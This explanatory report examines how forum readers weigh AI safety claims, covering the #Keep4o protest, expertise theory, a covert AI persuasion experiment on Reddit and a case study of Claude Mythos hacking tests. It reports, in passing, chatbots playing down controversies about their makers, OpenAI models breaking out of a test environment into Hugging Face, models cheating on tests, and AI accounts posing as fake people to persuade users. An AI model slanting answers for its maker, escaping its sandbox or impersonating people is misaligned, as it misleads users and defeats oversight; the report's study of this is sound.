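A chatbot's answers might also influence what users think of its maker. Finke and Casper (2026) report in *Corporate Loyalty* that some AI systems play down controversies about their own creators. People who ask a favorite chatbot whether to believe its maker's announcements could therefore get a slanted answer.

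### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

Attachment to a product can also make people reject its maker's safety decisions. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, users protested on X under the hashtag #Keep4o, and OpenAI restored the old model for paying customers within days. In September, the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the service could switch models during a sensitive or emotional conversation, regardless of which model the user had picked. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, with about two weeks' notice.

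OpenAI gave safety reasons for some of this. In April 2025 it had withdrawn an update that made GPT-4o too flattering, and it later said GPT-5 reduced "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance". Altman said the company had made ChatGPT restrictive to be careful about mental health, according to *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026).

In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analyzed 1,482 English posts from the first nine days of the protest. About 27 percent expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13 percent described depending on it for work or other practical tasks. One user wrote that the model had saved them from anxiety and depression. Another compared OpenAI to a "tyrant parent" who snatches a child's plate away.

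Lai also found that 52 percent of posts with words such as "forced" or "imposed" demanded rights, compared with 15 percent of posts with little or no language about losing a choice. Only 31 posts used such strong words, and 381 accounts wrote the whole collection, so this is a clue about how the protest grew and not a measure of what most ChatGPT users felt.

The protest became more about safety measures once OpenAI began switching models during conversations. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026. Users made a specific demand in 27,560 of them. In 46 percent of those, they wanted OpenAI to explain its decisions or take responsibility for them, and in 21 percent they wanted it to stop interfering with the model's behavior, for example through safety mechanisms or switching. Wu used GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the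 model in dispute, to sort the posts and has not yet tested how accurately it identified demands.

These users liked GPT-4o enormously, and many of them distrusted OpenAI as a result. Accepting OpenAI's claim about unhealthy reliance might have required a devoted user to see their own relationship with the model as a symptom. That gave them a strong motive to reject the claim, but it doesn't show that the claim was true. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) mentions a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement, which makes attachment itself a safety concern. The warning is plausible, but it makes any protest look like proof of harm. Even a very attached user could have been right that two weeks was too little notice.

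### Five camps

People can also be loyal to a view about AI. Open-model advocates want anyone to be able to download and run powerful models, and accelerationists want AI developed as fast as possible. Others fear a catastrophe or oppose AI altogether. Nobody seems to have surveyed how these camps judge safety claims, so the table is a rough guide based on what each has at stake. Many people belong to more than one camp or to none.

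| Camp | "This model is too dangerous to release" | "Our safeguards work" |
|---|---|---|
| Users loyal to one lab | Easy to believe from their lab, a stunt from a rival | Easy to believe from their lab, doubtful from a rival |
| Open-model advocates | A pretext for restricting downloads | An excuse for making models refuse harmless requests |
| Accelerationists | An exaggeration that delays progress | Easy to believe, and a reason to release sooner |
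| People worried about catastrophe | Easy to believe, and perhaps an understatement | Doubtful, especially for more capable models |
| Anti-AI users | Advertising for an overrated product | Doubtful, because AI is already doing harm |

An open-model advocate and an anti-AI user may both call a warning marketing, one because they want the model and the other because they think it is worthless. Their upvotes look like agreement, though they would disagree about almost any evidence. A commenter's judgment is more informative when it goes against their own camp. If a regular on r/LocalLLaMA says a lab was right to withhold a model, other readers should want to know what persuaded them.

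Camps differ in what they know and expect, as well as in their loyalties. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed AI experts and distinguished the belief that AI will remain a tool from the belief that it will develop its own drives. Among experts who knew the term "scalable oversight", meaning the supervision of AI systems too capable for people to check unaided, 15 percent agreed that we can always just turn an AI off, compared with 41 percent of those less familiar with the term. Learning about safety research may have changed some minds, or people who were already worried may have been more likely to read it. Either way, some disagreements between camps are about facts that evidence could settle.

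### "Fanboy" and "hater"

Commenters can avoid someone's evidence by calling them a fanboy or a hater. Suppose someone who posts every day in r/ClaudeAI argues that an Anthropic safeguard works and links to an independent evaluation. Their loyalty might explain why they looked for the evaluation, but it doesn't change the results. If they had said only that the safeguard always worked for them, their loyalty would matter more, because readers would be relying on their memory and judgment. Similarly, when a "hater" points out a flaw in a test and anyone can check it, their dislike of the company doesn't affect whether the flaw is real.

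Nobody seems to have counted how often these words end arguments about AI safety. The closest figure is from Wu, who found that 13 percent of the #Keep4o posts with a specific demand objected to labels such as "addicted" or "delusional", or to accusations that the campaign was spam or the work of fake accounts. This figure measures complaints about the labels rather than how often people used them, but it suggests that many protesters felt people were diagnosing them instead of answering their arguments.

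In November 2025, the OpenAI researcher Roon wrote that GPT-4o was "an insufficiently aligned model and I hope it dies soon", and later deleted the post. Users could have asked which tests showed that the model was insufficiently aligned. But people who thought of GPT-4o as a friend also read that someone at OpenAI wanted it to die, which gave them an easy reason to ignore the safety claim.

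## How do readers work out which commenters know the subject?

Most readers of a thread about a safety claim can't judge the claim themselves. Someone who has never trained a language model has no good way to tell whether a test of one makes sense, so they have to decide which commenters to believe. The philosopher John Hardwig thought that a layperson's trust in an expert is always blind.

In *Experts*, Alvin Goldman (2001) asked how a novice could reasonably choose between two experts who contradict each other. He listed five kinds of evidence that could help: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials and other appraisals, the experts' interests, and their track records. His examples include jurors, who at least know the witnesses' names. Most of this evidence is weaker in an anonymous thread, though track records can be easier to check.

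### Goldman's evidence in an anonymous thread

An expert's argument usually rests on statements that a novice can't verify. Goldman thought a novice could still learn something by watching the debate. If one side answers every objection and the other never answers any, the first probably knows more. He was warier of speed and polish, since a coached witness can have both. On a forum, an unanswered objection means little, because the other person may be offline. Readers also need some knowledge of the subject to recognize an answer, since a technical reply that doesn't address the objection can look like a rebuttal to a novice.

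Agreement among commenters counts only if they are at least partly independent, which Goldman showed with Bayes' rule. Let $X$ and $Y$ mean that two commenters each endorse a claim $H$. The likelihood ratio for their joint endorsement is

$$\frac{P(X, Y \mid H)}{P(X, Y \mid \neg H)} = \frac{P(X \mid H)}{P(X \mid \neg H)} \times \frac{P(Y \mid X, H)}{P(Y \mid X, \neg H)}$$

If the second commenter repeats whatever the first one says, the last fraction is 1 and the second endorsement adds no evidence. The same is true if the second commenter follows the first only some of the time, as long as they are equally likely to do so whether the claim is true or false.

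If each commenter is twice as likely to endorse a true claim as a false one, three independent endorsements raise a reader's confidence from 50 percent to 89 percent. One endorsement and two copies of it raise it only to 67 percent, and further copies add nothing. Commenters who all read the same blog post that morning are closer to copies than to independent sources. A second commenter does add evidence if they checked the first one's reasons and would have noticed a mistake.

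Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement, since a degree means that established experts were satisfied with someone's knowledge. Anonymous accounts have no such credentials, and karma is a poor substitute because most voters aren't experts. A recommendation from a specialist who posts under their own name is a better substitute.

Goldman thought that an expert's interests are often among the easiest things for a novice to find out. He cited a study of research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38 percent of studies funded by nonprofits reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those funded by drug companies. But interests may be the hardest thing to find out in an anonymous thread, where a reader can't see whether a commenter owns shares in a lab, works for its rival or makes a living from open-weight models.

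Knowing someone's interests doesn't always show which way they are biased. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, compares the AI industry to tobacco companies and expects people whose careers depend on AI to play down its danger. Commenters who call warnings marketing expect the same people to exaggerate the danger. Coxon's equity in OpenAI could likewise create a bias in either direction.

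Goldman suggests that track records may be a novice's best evidence of who is an expert. Hardly anyone today can work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day can check by looking up. A person whose forecasts keep coming true must know something, even if nobody else understands how they make them. Forum readers can often check a commenter's old predictions, unlike jurors assessing a witness, because old comments remain public and dated.

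But a good record can also be luck. If 1,000 commenters guess the answers to five yes-or-no questions, about 31 will get all five right, and people will share those commenters' old comments. Goldman replied that many questions have a huge number of possible answers, so guessing rarely works. A commenter who said beforehand which part of a safeguard would fail, and how, deserves more credit than one who said only that it would fail. This doesn't help with claims about superintelligence, because there are few results to check so far.

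### People who can talk about work they can't do

The sociologist Harry Collins spent years among physicists who were trying to detect gravitational waves, and by the late 1990s he was joining in their technical arguments without being a physicist. He and Robert Evans call this fluency in a field's language interactional expertise, and they distinguish it from contributory expertise, the ability to do the work.

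*Expertise Revisited I* (Collins and Evans, 2015) includes part of an argument from 2000 between Collins and Barry Barish, who directed the LIGO detector project. Barish said that the planned 4-kilometer detectors only had to match the noise level of a 40-meter prototype, because the extra length would provide the rest of the sensitivity. Collins asked whether the prototype used power recycling, a technique the larger detectors would need. It did not, and Barish agreed that the new configuration could introduce new noise, though he considered this a dull engineering problem rather than a fundamental one.

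Collins later passed as a gravitational-wave physicist in an imitation game, a test in which judges try to tell a real member of a group from a pretender by their answers. His task was easier because the organizers banned mathematical questions, nobody asked personal ones, and editors removed obvious clues from the writing style.

Collins and Evans propose, as a bold conjecture, that a person with enough interactional expertise (fluency in a field's language without practice in the field) could match a practitioner in any test that uses language alone. A comment thread is such a test. If they are right, readers cannot tell from comments alone whether a fluent commenter has ever trained a model or secured a network.

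Hands-on experience may matter less than it seems. Collins and Evans argue that people who only talk about the work can make technical judgments as well as those who do it, and that managers and peer reviewers routinely rely on this kind of knowledge. A journalist who has interviewed alignment researchers for ten years might explain their disagreements better than a programmer who has trained a small model. Pointing out that the journalist has never trained a model would not answer the journalist's argument.

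Collins needed years of conversation with specialists to get this far, and people who have picked up the vocabulary from other threads have not done anything comparable. Collins and Evans also warn that a clear explanation can make readers feel they understand a science when they don't. Collins annotated the transcript of his argument with Barish, challenging readers to work out what he should ask next. Forum readers can use a similar test by looking at how a commenter responds to a good objection. A commenter who understands the subject can usually say what would settle the objection or why it fails, while one who has only learned the words tends to repeat the original point.

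### Expert on which part?

A single safety claim can involve several fields. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a security engineer could judge how well OpenAI had sealed the test environment and how hard the intrusion was. A machine-learning researcher could say more about how the training and reduced guardrails might have affected the models' behavior, and whether the results would carry over to other tasks. An alignment researcher would be better able to say whether the models were cheating on a test, as models had done before, or showing a more general willingness to ignore limits.

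Commenters seldom say when they are speaking outside their own field. Marcus Hutchins was speaking as a security expert when he criticized OpenAI's badly sealed environments. He may also be right that the company's statement was mainly a PR announcement, but corporate publicity is outside his field.

Knowing one part very well leaves a lot of uncertainty about the whole. Suppose a warning is true only if three separate things are true: the model can find serious vulnerabilities, the test reflects what it would do in the real world, and the safeguards would fail to stop it. A security engineer who is 95 percent sure of the first, and has only a vague 60 percent confidence in each of the others, should put the probability of the warning at

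$$0.95 \times 0.6 \times 0.6 \approx 0.34$$

if the three are independent. The engineer can write with great authority about vulnerabilities and still have good reason to think that the warning is probably false. A reader who notices only the authority may come away with 95 percent.

Yampolskiy makes a similar point about AI researchers who dismiss the risk of catastrophe. Most of them do not study safety, and he compares them to a cement expert, who doesn't necessarily know where a building's emergency exits should go. He has a point, but he is also an advocate, and a rule that only safety researchers count as experts on AI risk would favor his side, because people who think the risk is negligible have little reason to spend a career on it.

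In Goldman's strong sense, experts have many true beliefs about the main questions in their field and can use them to answer new ones. In a weaker sense, someone can be an expert by knowing the evidence and what prominent researchers think of it, even if their own conclusions are mostly wrong. Readers can sometimes identify people who know the literature on superintelligence, but not yet those who are right about it, because nobody has built a superintelligence and seen what it does. Readers who defer to experts on this subject are therefore mostly relying on expertise in the weaker sense.

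### Commenters who work at the labs

Lab employees often know more than anyone else in a thread, but they also have more at stake. A 2025 post on LessWrong and the EA Forum accused the researchers who founded Anthropic of being "moderate accelerationists". The writer argued that they had sped up AI by building GPT-2 and GPT-3 at OpenAI and then starting a competitor, and that their safety reasons for doing so were flawed.

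An Anthropic employee replied that many of the post's factual claims were wrong. The employee said they had joined in 2021 and would have quit and spoken out years earlier if the post were accurate, but lacked the time or energy for a detailed response. They also said their detailed views drew on a lot of non-public information.

Outsiders can learn little from an employee's denial, because an employee who knew the accusation was false would write one, but so might an employee who had come to identify with the company. Replies from other staff aren't a fair sample either, because employees who agree with a criticism of their employer have good reasons to keep quiet. A thread could therefore contain several denials from staff and no confirmations whether or not the criticism was true. Silence is also hard to interpret, because the information that would clear a lab may be confidential.

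Readers could assess the employee's more specific statements. Before joining, or when a new issue arose, the employee had written down conditions for quitting and had resolved not to count pay or pledged donations as a reason to stay. When someone asked for examples, the employee listed a severe or willful violation of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (its published rules for handling increasingly dangerous models), misleading the public about that policy, and abolishing the Long-Term Benefit Trust without a good replacement.

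Other commenters then questioned these conditions. One asked why Anthropic's later rewrite of the policy did not count as a violation, and what would count as one. Another argued that the trust had formal power over the board but little influence in practice. If so, the company could keep the trust and still lose the protection that the employee valued.

The most useful contributions from insiders were small corrections. In the argument about the trust, a commenter pointed out that Anthropic's website listed four trustees out of a maximum of five, which readers could check without trusting the commenter. The post now includes a correction with the same number. An early investor corrected the order in which the company's backers had invested, and a footnote now gives the right order.

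Insiders don't know everything about their own company. A commenter on the same post had asked several Anthropic employees whether the company had an explicit policy of not advancing the frontier of AI, as the investor Dustin Moskovitz had believed. By the commenter's account, some said it had never been an explicit commitment, only something the company had generally been trying to do. An engineer who knows exactly how a model performed may know no more than an outsider about what the founders promised investors.

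### Accounts that were not people

All of this assumes the commenter is a person. On the subreddit r/changemyview, people post an opinion for others to argue against and award a "delta" to anyone who changes their mind. From November 2024 to March 2025, University of Zurich researchers used 34 accounts to post AI-written comments there without telling anyone.

*How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) describes the system and analyzes 1,532 of its comments. For each post, language models wrote 16 possible replies, AI judges chose one through a tournament, and the account posted it after a random delay. For some replies, another model first guessed the user's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their past posts. The accounts claimed to be, among others, a rape survivor, a trauma counselor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter.

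The moderators learned of the study in March, when the researchers wrote to them. On April 26 the moderators told the forum's users in a long post, which is now in the AI Incident Database's *META* (2025). The researchers apologized for breaking the forum's rules, but said the question was important enough to justify breaking them and that they had reviewed every comment by hand for harm. The moderators complained that the researchers had switched from the arguments their ethics commission approved to personalized ones without consulting it again. They asked the university to apologize and to keep the study from being published.

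The university gave the principal investigator a formal warning, but said the risks were minimal and that suppressing the results would be disproportionate. Reddit banned the accounts and issued "formal legal demands" against the researchers, and its chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*. The researchers' draft paper disappeared from public view.

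In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the experiment one of the worst violations of research ethics she had ever seen. Sara Gilbert of Cornell questioned whether people on the forum would still trust that they weren't talking to bots, and whether the community could serve its purpose if they didn't.

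One reader who commented on the article asked why it mattered that an AI had written the words, since everyone on Reddit uses a pseudonym. It doesn't matter much for an argument that readers can check. If a comment points out that a test environment had a path to the internet, readers can check that whether a person or a bot wrote it. But many comments rely on the writer's word. "I used to run safety tests at a lab" is evidence only if the writer actually did so. Another reader replied that being willing to change your mind online depends on feeling that you are talking to a real person, and expected to become unpersuadable if AI comments became common.

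### What the signals cost to fake

The Zurich accounts provide unusually good evidence about faking expertise, because everyone now knows that the people behind the comments did not exist.

Anyone can claim a job title on an anonymous site, but Jaidka and Ahmed found that the accounts claimed formal training or professional expertise in only 59 comments (4 percent). They appealed to direct personal experience in 991 (65 percent). One account told a user "I work in tech" and described construction workers who explained social issues better than most political analysts. Claims like these sound modest, and nobody can look them up. A title attached to a real name is harder to fake, because other people can compare it with published papers or a lab's website.

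Even researchers have relied on what people write about themselves to identify experts. In *Tweeting AI*, Manikonda and Kambhampati (2017) compared the public's tweets about AI with those of 9,851 "experts". They started with about 100 known experts, looked through the accounts those people followed, and kept the ones whose profiles included words such as "researcher" or "vision" and no words associated with politics, business or the news. The follows were better evidence of expertise than the profiles, because anyone can write "researcher" in a profile and it is harder to get an expert to follow you. But experts also follow friends, employers and accounts they find funny.

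Readers can now learn very little about a commenter from a fluent paragraph about reward hacking or sandbox escapes. Learning the jargon once took a good deal of reading, but anyone can now use a language model to produce it in seconds.

Citations are also easy to fake. Three-quarters of the Zurich AI comments appealed to outside sources such as laws, research or other publications. Compared with human counterarguments on the same forum, they appealed to authority more often and relied more on outside sources than on experience. A reader who took citations as a sign of a careful human would have been more inclined to trust the bots. Bots could just as easily copy the Hacker News habit of citing papers and news reports.

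Checking a link takes as little effort as posting one. In a thread with thousands of readers, only one has to open the paper and report that it doesn't support the comment. Being caught embarrasses a commenter with a reputation but matters little to someone using a throwaway account, so a link from a new account should count for very little if the reader hasn't opened it.

Code and test results are harder to fake if other people can run them. AI can easily produce a convincing program or chart, but a false result won't come out the same way on a stranger's computer. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the open-source project curl, offered evidence closer to this kind when he reported on a test of Claude Mythos. Most commenters can't test a model that the lab has restricted, so readers often lack the best signal in the disputes where they need it most.

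Honestly building a long history of good comments takes years, but someone can buy an old account, or gain karma on easy subjects and rely on it when commenting on hard ones. The Zurich accounts had public totals of 6 to 12 deltas each after about four months, which gave them a visible record of changing people's minds. Deltas measure persuasion and karma measures popularity, so a reader who wants to know whether a commenter was right has to find their old claims and see how they turned out.

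Dismissing a claim confidently takes little effort and can make a commenter seem intelligent. Students in Amabile's study judged harsh reviewers to be more intelligent. Experts also sometimes dismiss a claim in one sentence because they have seen the same mistake many times, but they can usually name the mistake when asked.

### Can a thread defend itself?

Readers who think they can recognize an AI-written comment are probably overconfident. Jaidka and Ahmed cite research in which people struggled to tell AI-written text from human writing and often found the AI text credible.

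In a 2024 randomized trial that Jaidka and Ahmed describe, people who debated a language model that tailored its arguments to them changed their views more than people who debated humans. The model's advantage was smaller when it did not tailor its arguments.

However, most people in a thread are reading someone else's argument rather than debating, so the trial doesn't show how much a fake commenter would change these readers' opinion of a safety claim. The person the commenter replies to might be affected more than they are.

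Forums now use software, rules and moderators against automated comments. Reddit's spam filters eventually hid 21 of the 34 Zurich accounts, according to Administrata's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*. That is consistent with the moderators' list of accounts that were still active, which has 13 names. The operation was fairly small, and the people running it had no commercial motive and eventually confessed. r/changemyview bans undisclosed AI comments and Hacker News bans generated ones, but both bans depend mostly on people choosing to comply.

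Readers could try to identify the bots themselves, but they would probably accuse a lot of humans. Suppose AI writes 5 percent of the comments in a thread, and a suspicious reader correctly spots 70 percent of these and wrongly suspects 10 percent of the human ones. The share of this reader's accusations that are correct is

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.7}{0.05 \times 0.7 + 0.95 \times 0.1} \approx 0.27$$

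so nearly three out of four would hit a real person, perhaps one who writes formally or learned English as a second language. This is a good reason for forums to discourage public accusations. r/changemyview has a rule against accusing others of arguing in bad faith, and its moderators had to reassure users that they could discuss the Zurich accounts without breaking it.

Paid commenters are harder to detect than bots. Someone paid by a lab or campaign group to argue about AI policy can write their own comments, answer questions and have a real job history. Hacker News asks users to email the moderators about suspected shills rather than accuse them in the thread. Moderators can look for accounts that vote together or share an internet connection, which readers can't see. But moderators can't see who is being paid, so a paid commenter who works alone and writes well is likely to pass as independent.

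## How accurate were the forums about Claude Mythos?

Forum verdicts on Claude Mythos Preview can be checked against public evidence, which is rare for safety claims because the evidence usually stays private or takes years to appear. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic said the model was too good at hacking to release to everyone. Commenters judged the claim that day, and over the next two months a government institute, Mozilla, the maintainer of curl and a research group published evidence about it.

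### What Anthropic claimed

In *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic said it would give Mythos to 11 partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain important software. They would use it to fix flaws before models with similar abilities became common.

The announcement described a leap in finding vulnerabilities, which are software mistakes an attacker could use, and in building exploits, which are working attacks that use those mistakes, for example to take control of a computer. An attacker needs both skills, and a model can be good at one and poor at the other.

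Anthropic said Mythos had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine remotely.

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared Mythos with Anthropic's next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 had found flaws in the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript, but had turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos did so 181 times. In another test, on about 1,000 open-source projects, Mythos took complete control of ten programs and Opus 4.6 of none. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) later wrote in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that the skill of turning flaws into exploits had concerned them most.

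Outsiders could check very little of this in April. Maintainers had patched fewer than 1 percent of the flaws, and publishing the rest would have helped attackers. Carlini and colleagues admitted that this made some claims hard to verify, so they published cryptographic hashes of some of the secret reports. A hash is a short code computed from a document, and any change to the document changes the code. Once Anthropic publishes a report, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the company had the same document in April, although a match doesn't show how serious the flaw is.

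According to the Claude Mythos *System Card* (2026), Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy did not require the company to hold the model back, so readers could reasonably ask what else might have influenced the decision.

### What people said about it

Many people in the Hacker News thread about the announcement were tired of hearing that each new model would change everything. Some dismissed the announcement as pure marketing. One commenter thought Mythos was a disappointment and that Anthropic was scaring the public to make the model look impressive. Others said AI companies had been raising false alarms since GPT-2. Another commenter pointed out that news of such a powerful model might persuade customers to buy the one already on sale. That could be true however good Mythos was, and at least one commenter thought holding it back was both sensible and good for business.

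The most useful skeptic in the thread looked up the OpenBSD flaw and found that OpenBSD had patched it as a reliability problem. It had no CVE, the identifier security researchers use to track known vulnerabilities. This doesn't contradict Anthropic, which had said only that the flaw could crash a machine, but it was a good reason to ask how severe the thousands of undisclosed flaws were.

Other commenters said existing models could already do this, and one mentioned $10,000 in pending rewards for bugs found partly with them. The best-known evidence for this view came from *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* by AISLE, a startup that uses AI to find and fix vulnerabilities and so competes with Anthropic in this area. AISLE took flaws that Anthropic had showcased, isolated the relevant code and gave it to small, cheap models. All eight models tested recognized a flaw in the operating system FreeBSD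 that Mythos had found and exploited.

The study appeared on Hacker News as *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found*, and the thread had 391 points within two hours. The user johnfn, who had complained to dang about hostility over AI, gave the main objection: "Mythos scoured the entire continent for gold and found some." AISLE had pointed its models at a small, specific section of code.

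For example, suppose a program has 1,000 functions and ten of them contain a flaw. A cheap model flags 90 percent of the flawed functions, but also 20 percent of the sound ones. If researchers show it only flawed code, it appears 90 percent accurate. If it scans the whole program, it reports nine real flaws and 198 false ones, and someone has to check all 207.

A commenter in the same thread had recently used a few simple prompts to find many bugs in Redis, a widely used database. Weaker models had failed at the same job, but the models that succeeded were available to anyone for $20 a month. This experience counts against both the idea that small models are good enough and the idea that only Mythos could find serious bugs.

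AISLE partly answered the objection in a follow-up, *System Over Model*. This time its software scanned a whole codebase without being told where to look, and it detected the FreeBSD flaw in repeated tests, even with a very small model. It also found new bugs that FreeBSD's maintainers confirmed. AISLE already knew about the FreeBSD flaw when it ran these tests, so the new bugs are better evidence.

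In LessWrong's discussion of the study, one self-described skeptic was more surprised that human researchers had missed these flaws than that an AI had found them. A Hacker News commenter thought a flaw could survive for decades just because nobody was looking. That may explain some of the old bugs, but it is less convincing for the one Mythos found in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tools had tested five million times.

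In May, the security writer Bruce Schneier made a different comparison in *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (2026). He noted that anyone could use GPT-5.5. If it really was as good, holding back Mythos would protect people much less. He also described a smaller, cheaper model as "just as good" with more help from the user, a claim that went well beyond what AISLE's first study had shown.

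A few people questioned Anthropic's reason for restricting the model. One commenter wrote that the company didn't have enough computing power to offer Mythos widely, and that this seemed more relevant than the danger.

Others thought the exploits were the important part. One argued that a model that could build them without guidance would let far more people attack software, however impressive the flaws were. Willison quoted Anthropic's exploit results on his blog the same day, including a browser attack that combined four vulnerabilities.

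Some people overestimated Mythos. At LifeArchitect, Alan D. Thompson suggested that it was an early artificial superintelligence. On Hacker News, an admirer called it a "zero day machine", meaning that it found flaws unknown to the software's developers, and cited its success rate on Firefox. But Anthropic's Firefox experiment used flaws that Mozilla had already patched, so it measured how well the models could build exploits rather than find new flaws.

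Skeptics who wanted to believe that Mythos was nothing special accepted a study by AISLE, a competitor, with less scrutiny than they gave Anthropic's announcement. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, a post on the EA Forum, complained that people often cited this study, AISLE's first, for far more than it claimed. The post compared what the small models did to describing how a lockpick might work without making one and trying it. AISLE itself had acknowledged that building working exploits might require abilities like those of Mythos.

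### What the tests found

The UK government's AI Security Institute published the first detailed outside test in April. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos solved 73 percent of the institute's expert-level hacking puzzles. No model could solve any of these before April 2025.

AISI also built a 32-step simulated attack on a company's network that would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. The network had no defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access. AISI could not say how the model would do against a well-defended network.

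These results were strong evidence that the announcement was more than marketing, because AISI had no product to sell and had designed the tests itself.

Mozilla supplied evidence about Mythos's ability to find flaws. An earlier scan with Opus 4.6 led it to fix 22 security bugs in Firefox 148, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos finds 271 Firefox flaws*. Mythos then identified 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150. Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, said that in 2025 a single bug of this kind would have been a red alert.

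Mozilla's second scan of Firefox found about 12 times as many bugs as its first, but this was not a controlled comparison. The scans covered different versions of Firefox, and Mozilla may have searched harder the second time. However, Mozilla had already built its system for finding and checking bugs before it got Mythos, and its engineers said that a better model improved every stage of the process.

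AISI next tested GPT-5.5, which also completed the 32-step attack. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported that the two models performed similarly, and Schneier relied on the same evaluation. His title is about finding flaws, but AISI's tasks also required models to exploit them, so the results don't show how the models compare at finding flaws alone.

On May 11, Stenberg published his result in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*. He wrote that Anthropic's program had offered him access to the model, but after weeks of delay someone else ran it on curl and sent him a report. The report listed five "confirmed" security vulnerabilities. After several hours of checking, curl's security team agreed that one was a vulnerability and rated it low severity. Three of the others were behavior that curl's documentation already described, and one was an ordinary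 bug. The report also described about 20 bugs that it didn't classify as vulnerabilities, with almost no false alarms.

Stenberg concluded that the hype around Mythos had been "primarily marketing". He saw no evidence that Mythos was significantly better than earlier AI tools at finding problems, but he warned that this was one codebase and that Mythos might be much better on others. He also said that all modern AI models were now good at finding security flaws.

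In the Hacker News thread about his post, one commenter called curl a very good data point and Mythos "just another tool". Another thought it was too early to tell whether Mythos was weak or curl had few vulnerabilities left to find. This commenter said that Mythos would be proven to be hype if researchers and new tools found many more vulnerabilities in curl over the next 6 to 12 months.

Meanwhile, the AI Security Institute (AISI) had received a newer version of Mythos. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that this version finished the 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5. The newer Mythos also finished a second simulation, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

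Ten attempts per model are too few on their own to show that one model is better. If we split nine successes at random between two sets of ten attempts, a gap of three or more appears about 37 percent of the time. Readers who said in early May that GPT-5.5 was as good had reasonable evidence, and the 6 to 3 result alone should not have changed their minds much.

AISI's shorter tasks couldn't separate the models either, because they had become too easy. Mythos succeeded every time on the six longest of these tasks, and GPT-5.5 succeeded every time on five of the six. When two models score close to the maximum, the tasks can't measure how much better one is than the other.

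On May 22, Anthropic reported in an update on *Project Glasswing* (2026) that the project's partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities in their own software. Mythos had flagged 6,202 more in open-source projects. Reviewers, nearly all from independent security firms, had checked 1,752 of these and judged 1,587 (90.6 percent) to be real and 1,094 (62.4 percent) to be high or critical severity.

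Mythos had found many serious vulnerabilities, but it had overrated the severity of more than a third of the ones that reviewers checked. Anthropic's April figures were better, with its contractors agreeing exactly with the model's severity rating in 89 percent of 198 reports. The two figures measure slightly different things, but the commenter who looked up the OpenBSD flaw had good reason to wonder about severity.

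### Epoch AI's synthesis

On June 11, the research group Epoch AI published *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), which combined public results from about 15 hacking benchmarks into one score and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos reached its score about seven months earlier than the trend predicted, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

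The benchmarks mostly measure exploit building. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos was a major advance in this skill and much better at it than GPT-5.5. The two models' intervals overlap, but some of the uncertainty comes from the trend and affects both equally, so the gap is probably more certain than the overlap suggests. Newer and harder tests supported this conclusion, including ExploitGym, which OpenAI's models were taking when they broke into Hugging Face.

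Epoch AI also explained why the models had looked equal. Some tests had used an early version of Mythos, which was very close to GPT-5.5, and others were so easy that both models scored near the maximum. The people who called the models equal may have been right, because they were describing a weaker version of Mythos than the one Anthropic gave its partners.

The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Twenty-one major organizations recorded 142 percent more serious vulnerabilities in April than the 2025 average, and 262 percent more in May. The increase coincided with the release of Mythos, but also with up to $100 million in free use of it and a similar program from OpenAI. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much on running them. Epoch AI thought the main advantage of Mythos might be that it raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging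 which flaws were severe, which would save human reviewers a lot of work.

### What happened to curl next

The six-month minimum for the commenter's test of curl has passed, and people have found many more vulnerabilities. *curl up 2026 summary* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that by late May the project had already confirmed 12 for its next release. Stenberg noticed many people repeating that curl was one of the most carefully checked programs in the world. He thought that might be true, but said it didn't mean curl had no security problems left.

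Curl's June release fixed 18 vulnerabilities, a record for the project. Four were medium severity and 14 were low, according to SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl*. By AISLE's own count, reported in Paganini (2026), *Curl Fixes a 25-Year-Old Bug in Its Largest CVE Release Yet*, AISLE found six of them, and researchers using Anthropic's and OpenAI's models found one each. If all 18 were in the code that Mythos scanned, Mythos had caught about 6 percent of them.

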